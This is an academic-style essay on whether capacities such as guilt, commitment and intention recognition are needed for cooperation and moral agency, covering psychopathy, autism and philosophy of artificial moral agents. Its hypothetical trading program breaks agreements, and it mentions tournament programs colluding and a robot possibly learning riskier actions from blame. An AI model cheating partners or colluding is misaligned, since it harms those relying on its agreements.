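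Cooperation is harder to sustain when strangers meet only once, because kinship and direct reciprocity don't help, and reputation helps only if enough people know it. If people know the reputation of one stranger in ten, Nowak's condition requires b to be more than ten times c. The commitment model sustains cooperation in this setting with b only twice c. This is the strongest argument that any of the capacities is necessary. But the model's agents only have to compare two payoffs, and someone else has to enforce the compensation. Punishers who make no agreements can also sustain cooperation in the same model if the penalty is high enough.

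Without enforcement, the other capacities offer little. An intention recogniser has no history to learn from. A guilt-prone agent may cooperate, but it earns less than a defector unless potential partners can detect its guilt, as Frank's cook does.

Large groups weaken several of the routes. For example, network clustering protects an agent with 50 neighbours only if b is more than 50 times c. But the evidence for the capacities in groups comes largely from games with five or six members. In larger groups, restricting outsiders' access to the common good worked especially well, and a fence can provide some of that restriction.

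The functional reading is therefore too strong. The models support the weaker claim that the capacities let agents cooperate under a wider range of conditions. The capacities can make a large difference when noise is moderate, or when agents meet only once and their agreements are enforceable.

### Psychopathy and autism

People provide a different kind of test, because some have less of a capacity than others. Psychopathy, a group of personality traits that includes callousness and manipulation, involves reduced guilt. *When empathy leads to aggression* cites studies in which psychopaths correctly identified morally wrong actions but showed no guilt or remorse for their own. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, likewise found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they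 would choose but not in what they judged acceptable.

A brain-imaging study, *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, provides similar evidence. People with more of the interpersonal traits of psychopathy differed in how activity in the anterior insula related to the guilt they expected to feel, but not in how it related to their judgments of how wrong the act was. The contrast between these two results was only just statistically significant.

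These findings fit the idea that guilt leads people to act on their moral knowledge. However, *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits are less sensitive to moral norms in their judgements as well as their decisions, so their judgement may not be intact. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, also note that findings are mixed on how much psychopathy reduces emotional reactions.

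Psychopathy also affects more than guilt. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that psychopathy had a stronger negative association than narcissism or Machiavellianism with affective empathy, the tendency to respond emotionally to what others feel. If someone with little guilt and little empathy cheats a friend, we can't tell which deficit caused it. Many of the studies in *Beyond Trolleyology* compared higher and lower scorers among students and online workers. The higher scorers evidently manage to study or hold a job among other people, perhaps because laws, reputation and self-interest restrain them in some of the ways guilt would.

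Liu (2024), in *Adolescents with autism spectrum disorder exhibit intact physical causal inference*, showed adolescents photographs of everyday social scenes. Autistic participants inferred physical causes about as well as non-autistic participants, but were notably worse at inferring people's intentions. If recognising intentions is the cornerstone of morality, we would expect autistic people to have difficulty with morality too.

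Some philosophers have drawn that conclusion. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) disputes it. According to that piece, Deborah Barnbaum takes the strongest position, excluding autistic people from the moral community, while Nathan Stout claims only that they struggle with the finer features of moral judgement.

Jeanette Kennett argued for the opposite view in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). Philosophers often explain the psychopath's indifference to morality by a lack of empathy. Kennett replied that autistic people are also said to lack empathy, yet they do not seem to share this indifference. She concluded that their moral thinking supports Kant's view that morality is based on reason, rather than Hume's view that it is based on sympathy.

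Later research distinguishes two parts of empathy, which weakens Kennett's conclusion about Hume but strengthens the case that mind-reading isn't necessary. Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* that autistic people on average find it harder to infer what others think and feel, but respond to others' feelings at least as much as other people do. People with psychopathy show the reverse pattern. So autistic people may well have the sympathy that Hume considered essential, despite finding it harder to read minds.

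Greenberg and colleagues gave a questionnaire about moral values to 307 autistic people and 415 others. Both groups scored the same on care, meaning concern for others. Among the autistic participants, care correlated with emotional responsiveness but not with skill at working out what others are thinking. Autistic participants were also more likely to endorse fairness over care, which fits what the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen and Jonathan Haidt have suggested, that people can reach moral judgements through rules as well as through empathy. The questionnaire measured what people said about right and wrong, not how they behaved.

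*An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* comes closer to studying behaviour. It reports that autistic participants were less likely to rationalise misconduct.

None of this shows that someone could be moral without any ability to recognise intentions, because autism reduces that ability without removing it. *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* calls the link between mind-reading and moral judgement in autism "far from clear". It describes a study in which autistic children who did worse than their peers on a difficult mind-reading test still detected a character's immoral intention. Those who failed the test completely tended to judge rule-breaking more rigidly. Some moral judgements, such as excusing an accident, may therefore require a little intention recognition, but further improvements in that ability may help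 less.

### From cooperation to morality

Even a proof that cooperation requires the capacities would not show that morality requires them, because cooperation can be wrong. A price-fixing cartel has to judge which members are likely to undercut the others, and hold them to their agreement. A criminal gang has to recognise informers and punish betrayal. Glynatsi and Knight describe a similar case among computer programs. A team from Southampton University entered 60 programs in a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, where they recognised each other, colluded to raise one member's score, and took the top three places.

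Cooperation would evolve in these models in the same way whether it harmed outsiders, as in a cartel, or helped them, as in a charity. Suppose the players are two companies, and each time one cooperates with the other, their customers lose 3. With b = 2 and c = 1, each company gains 1 when both cooperate, while the customers lose 6. The simulation would run exactly as before, because the customers' losses do not affect which strategy the companies copy.

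Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues have a reply to such cases. Their theory of morality as cooperation describes what people regard as moral, including loyalty to one's group, bravery, deference to superiors and respect for property. Gang members often do treat loyalty as a moral duty, as the theory predicts. The theory also explains why outsiders condemn the gang, since the gang damages cooperation in the larger society.

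The theory's main evidence is that people in many societies approve of cooperative behaviour, but this cannot show that they moralise nothing else. Moral foundations theory, which Greenberg and colleagues use, also includes sanctity, a concern with purity and holiness that has no obvious connection with sharing or reciprocity. Haidt suggests that loyalty, authority and sanctity evolved partly because they made groups more cohesive, so sanctity could then be explained by cooperation too. Duties to those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals or people not yet born, are harder to explain this way.

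The choice of moral theory affects how we read the findings on autism. Autistic participants scored lower than others on loyalty, authority and sanctity, which someone who equates morality with group cohesion might call a moral deficit, but someone who thinks morality consists mainly of care and fairness would not.

A descriptive theory also can't settle what is right. Most people would say that an employee who reports a cartel to the authorities acts well, even though the employee stops cooperating with colleagues and breaks a commitment to them, which would count as defection in the models.

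Such an employee might still need the capacities. Working out what customers would have paid without the cartel requires counterfactual reasoning, and guilt about overcharging them could motivate the employee to speak out. But the customers are not players in the cartel's game, so this guilt cannot depend on whether they feel guilty in return. It resembles non-social guilt, which dies out in well-mixed populations. The models therefore give the least support to the kind of guilt most likely to make someone leave a cartel or a gang.

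## Is an agent that has these capacities only in function a moral agent?

If guilt is conceptually necessary for moral agency, an agent without guilt would not be a moral agent, however well it behaved. Population models cannot show whether guilt is necessary in this sense, because that depends on what responsibility and guilt are.

Pereira and his co-authors need both the claim that moral agency requires capacities such as guilt and the claim that a machine has guilt if something in it plays the functional role of guilt. Most rival accounts include at most one of these claims. Philosophers who consider guilt essential tend to mean felt guilt, and guilt is usually not a requirement for those who think function is enough for moral agency.

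We can compare the accounts using an example in which two shops use programs to trade with each other. One program agrees to send goods but doesn't send them. This raises its guilt counter to the threshold, so it deducts γ from its own payoff and sends the goods for every later order. It works like the reforming defector in the guilt models, except that the wrong is a broken agreement.

### How much of guilt's role is enough?

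Pereira, who treats emotions as strategies, would say that the trading program has guilt in the sense that matters. He points out that "hardware" is a relative term, because a fixed set of instructions can act as hardware for the programs that run on it, whatever physical machine carries out the instructions. Looking for guilt in the silicon would therefore mean looking at the wrong level.

Critics of functionalism often reply that a simulation lacks the effects of the real thing, since nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. Functionalists think the mind is more like addition, which produces a real sum even when it is simulated. The trading program gives them some support, because its payment and later deliveries are real.

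But functionalism implies only that anything with the whole role of guilt has guilt, and that role has many parts. Guilty people believe that they have wronged someone. They usually feel worse if the harm was serious, and they stop feeling guilty if they learn that the other person had already released them from the promise. The trading program's counter would have risen even if the other shop had cancelled its order an hour before the delivery was due. A functionalist can therefore deny that the program has guilt without mentioning consciousness.

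Pereira suggests making the role richer by letting guilt respond to experience. After a game, an agent could ask whether it would have fared better if it had felt guilty earlier, and adjust its level of guilt accordingly. But the agent considers only its own results, so if cheating had earned it more, the same reasoning would lead it to feel less guilt. We don't usually consider it moral progress when people talk themselves out of guilt in this way.

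### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent is any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. An agent must interact with its environment (interactivity), be able to change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). None of these properties requires feelings, intentions or free will.

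They imagine watching two carers in a hospital through a security camera. One kills a patient and the other cures her. Both respond to new information and learn from earlier treatments. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the observer cannot tell which is which. They argue that anyone willing to call both carers moral agents before finding out has no good reason to stop calling the machine one afterwards.

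Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features the observer considers. Floridi and Sanders explain this with Menace, a device from 1961 that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each position, filled with coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made, and if it wins, the operator adds more of them. Someone who watches only a series of games sees a player that learns, while someone who can also see the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. Menace is therefore adaptable, and so an agent, only at the level where the boxes are hidden.

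The trading program is in the same position. The other shop sees that the program cheated once, paid, and then became reliable. It may reasonably conclude that the program has learned. The programmer can see the counter and knows that the rule never changed. The program is therefore a moral agent at the shop's level of abstraction, but it isn't an agent of any kind at the programmer's level.

Guilt makes no difference to this classification. A program that cheated on every order and got better at it with practice would also be a moral agent, though an evil one. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is good if all its actions stay within a limit defined in terms of what observers can measure, and evil if any action goes beyond it. If the limit forbids breaking agreements, the trading program is evil from its first order, however much compensation it pays. If the limit forbids only breaking an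 agreement without paying compensation, the program is good. Somebody has to choose the limit, and the program's guilt routine doesn't help with that choice.

This broad idea of a moral agent depends on separating accountability from responsibility. Something is accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right intentions. The trading program would be accountable for the missing goods but not to blame for them. Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that morality is about evaluation, so identifying a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame.

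The disagreement is partly about what "moral agent" means. If moral agents must by definition be open to blame, then the trading program isn't one, and Floridi and Sanders need not claim that it is responsible. Their distinction is still useful in practice, because the other shop can identify the program as the source of the problem and stop trading with it before anyone works out who was at fault.

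A more practical worry is that designers could blame their programs to avoid responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents differ from computers, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The designer of the trading program is clearly still responsible, since he can read the code and see exactly what it will do. If he appealed to the customer's level of abstraction to avoid blame, he would be ignoring what he knows. The question is harder for a language model, because its developers cannot find its rules of behaviour in its code.

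### Moor's four kinds

James Moor's classification allows for partial cases. Véliz summarises his four kinds of ethical agent, which the table applies to the trading program.

| Kind of agent | What it takes | Does the trading program qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences | Yes, because the other shop loses by its cheating |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers had ethics in mind, as with a cash machine | Yes, if they added guilt so that it would treat partners fairly |
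| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical problems and works out solutions itself | No, because the programmer decided what counts as a wrong |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | No |

The program's place in the table depends on its circumstances as well as its code. If it ran only in a simulation, no shop would lose anything, so it would not even be an ethical impact agent. If its designers had added the guilt routine purely to increase profits, it would not be an implicit ethical agent, although it would behave the same way.

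The controversial boundary is the one around explicit ethical agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues define the category broadly enough to include the trolley programs, but Véliz describes explicit agents as acting *from* ethics rather than in accordance with it. She argues that nothing could do this without feeling, and that explicit and full ethical agents are therefore the same kind.

### Does guilt have to be felt?

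In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) argues that only intentional beings can act, so people and dogs perform acts but a tree growing leaves does not. He also argues that praise and censure are appropriate only for conscious beings, who can feel pride or shame. By this standard, the trading program's payment is closer to growing leaves than to making amends. Its owner could raise γ to make cheating more expensive, but this would adjust the program rather than censure it.

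Véliz reaches a similar conclusion by imagining "moral zombies", which behave exactly as people do, including giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel nothing. She argues that they could not be moral agents, because a moral agent has to be answerable for what it does, which means being able to act for moral reasons. A zombie can't understand the reasons against hurting someone because it doesn't know what being hurt is like.

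In Véliz's example, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that it moved for the reason she gave. Véliz would regard the trading program as a tool. Its "values" are items on a list with numbers attached, and taking γ away does not punish the program, because it never cared about having γ.

The foot example is convincing because the woman's reason is her pain. Broken agreements are different. If the other shop never noticed that the goods were missing, it would still have been cheated, and understanding why seems to require knowing what an agreement is rather than remembering pain. Véliz accepts that people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, so the experience she requires is fairly general. Nobody denies that people born unable to feel physical pain are moral agents,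 but she can allow for them because they have other unpleasant feelings.

Véliz's argument about motivation is harder to answer. An agent that felt nothing might know that it had broken an agreement, but that wouldn't matter to it. Véliz follows Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Kantians reject that premise. Kennett's work on autism gives them some support, but the autistic people she discusses are conscious, and no human case can fully separate moral reasoning from feeling.

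Véliz also writes that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This is true of her main example, software that finds poor and vulnerable people for low-quality colleges to advertise to. It is less true of language models, which often change their answers when a user gives them a reason. She could reply that a language model processes the reason as text without feeling moved by it. But then her objection would no longer identify anything the machine is unable to do, and would depend entirely on the missing feeling.

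Jen Semler defends the opposite view in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*. According to MINT's summary of the article, she identifies four core capacities of a moral agent: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that an agent could have all four without being conscious.

The trading program lacks at least three of them. Its counter records missed deliveries without any concept of a wrong. If the programmer had attached the counter to orders placed on a Tuesday, the program would make amends for those instead. It doesn't respond to moral reasons, since it would pay γ even if the other shop had cancelled the order. It also couldn't apply what it has "learned" about deliveries to a different kind of wrong, such as lying about the quality of the goods. Semler's list therefore explains what the program is missing without appealing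 to consciousness.

An agent that passed all these tests is a harder case. Véliz holds that moral understanding includes knowing what suffering is like, so she would deny that an unconscious agent could have it. Semler's best reply is that we normally judge whether people understand a moral idea by whether they can use it, for example to recognise cruelty in an unfamiliar form or explain why an excuse fails. Véliz's best response is that we can rely on such tests with people because we already know that they feel. Passing them may be good evidence of understanding in a person but much weaker evidence in a machine that learned from human writing.

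People who accept Semler's list may also doubt that today's systems meet it, for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Developers and users set a system's objectives, and the system may never evaluate whether they are worth pursuing. The trading program, for example, never evaluated whether it should trade.

Neither side gives much support to the conceptual reading in the form Pereira needs. Véliz suggests that moral emotions such as guilt may be necessary for moral agency, and cites psychopaths as intelligent people who cannot appreciate morality because they lack such emotions. But she means felt emotions. Semler accepts agents without feelings, but her list includes neither guilt nor commitment. The case is better for intention recognition and counterfactual reasoning, which could plausibly count as parts of moral understanding.

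### Is the appearance of guilt enough?

Coeckelbergh's *Moral appearances* (2010) comes closest to combining Pereira's two claims. He agrees that current robots have no feelings, and adds that we may never be able to tell whether a robot has them. He thinks robots that merely follow rules would be dangerous because they would resemble psychopaths. But future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He calls such robots "quasi-moral" and finds them less troubling than they may seem, since human morality relies on appearances too.

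The trading program as described would be one of his rule-followers, because it pays but shows no sign of remorse. If it also sent a convincing apology and adjusted its tone to the other shop's annoyance, he might call it quasi-moral. The other shop's manager would then have much the same evidence as she has with a human supplier, whose guilt she cannot feel either.

However, appearances can mislead, as when defectors in the guilt models make payments but keep defecting. We can at least assume that human suppliers who resemble us in body and upbringing usually have feelings similar to ours when they use similar words. If a machine regularly behaved better after showing remorse, its remorse would function as guilt as well as look like it, and Coeckelbergh's position would be hard to distinguish from Pereira's.

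Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think the debate between functionalists and their opponents is stuck and has produced little of practical use. They propose asking instead how far, and in what ways, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. The shops could answer this for the trading program one practice at a time. They could let it make agreements, accept γ as compensation, and stop dealing with it after repeated failures, without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

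Véliz finds this kind of approach unsatisfying, because whether the program is a moral agent determines whether someone else has to take responsibility. If people blame the program, those who designed and deployed it may escape blame and become careless. This concern is serious, but we can take it into account when choosing practices without rejecting the approach. For example, letting the program make agreements does little harm as long as its owner remains liable for them.

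### Do people blame machines?

Some of these practices may develop regardless of what philosophers decide. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how readily people blame a machine compared with a human or a company. They recruited 614 people online in the United States and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed their checks.

Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in half the versions. Whether or not Jarvis knew, either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed, with half the versions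 having each outcome.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about and wanted the pollution. For two of the factors, the table shows roughly how much of the variation in each rating the factor explains, after allowing for the others.

| Rating | What Jarvis knew | What kind of agent Jarvis was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 19% | 0.1%, not significant |
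| Blame | 22% | 4% |
| Jarvis knew | 57% | not significant |
| Jarvis wanted it | 13% | not significant |

Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a robot or a company. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee, and they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. The results did not confirm an earlier finding by Malle, Magar and Scheutz that people blame robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions.

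Surprisingly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if the rain prevented any harm. Humans usually get more blame for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes participants look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot learning from such reactions might come to prefer riskier actions. However, the difference was only just statistically significant, and the similar difference for a robot that did not know about the pollution was not significant, so this result needs more support than the rest.

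The high ratings for the robot's knowledge are not very surprising, because the story had told participants that Jarvis knew. Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information", in case participants meant the robot's knowledge only figuratively. Participants did not prefer these wordings for the robot any more than for the human, which is more informative than the ratings. As for desire, they tended to disagree that any of the three agents had wanted the pollution.

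The "guilty mind" in this experiment is the legal concept, which covers what someone knew and wanted when doing harm. Nobody asked whether Jarvis felt guilty. A thief who feels no guilt still has a guilty mind in this sense. The trading program, by contrast, has something that works a little like guilt but keeps no record of whether it knew what it was doing. It would incur the same γ for cheating a partner as for sending nothing because of a fault in its stock list, so it cannot make the distinction that mattered most to the participants.

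Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken in blaming machines, but argue that the habit could acquire moral and legal significance if it became widespread. They included companies because people already treat them as able to act, intend and deserve blame. Companies are a problem for the view that responsibility requires consciousness, since a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. Véliz could answer that a company at least contains people who can understand what they did wrong and change how it operates. The trading program contains no such people, so a shop that wants more than its γ has to take its complaint to the program's owner.
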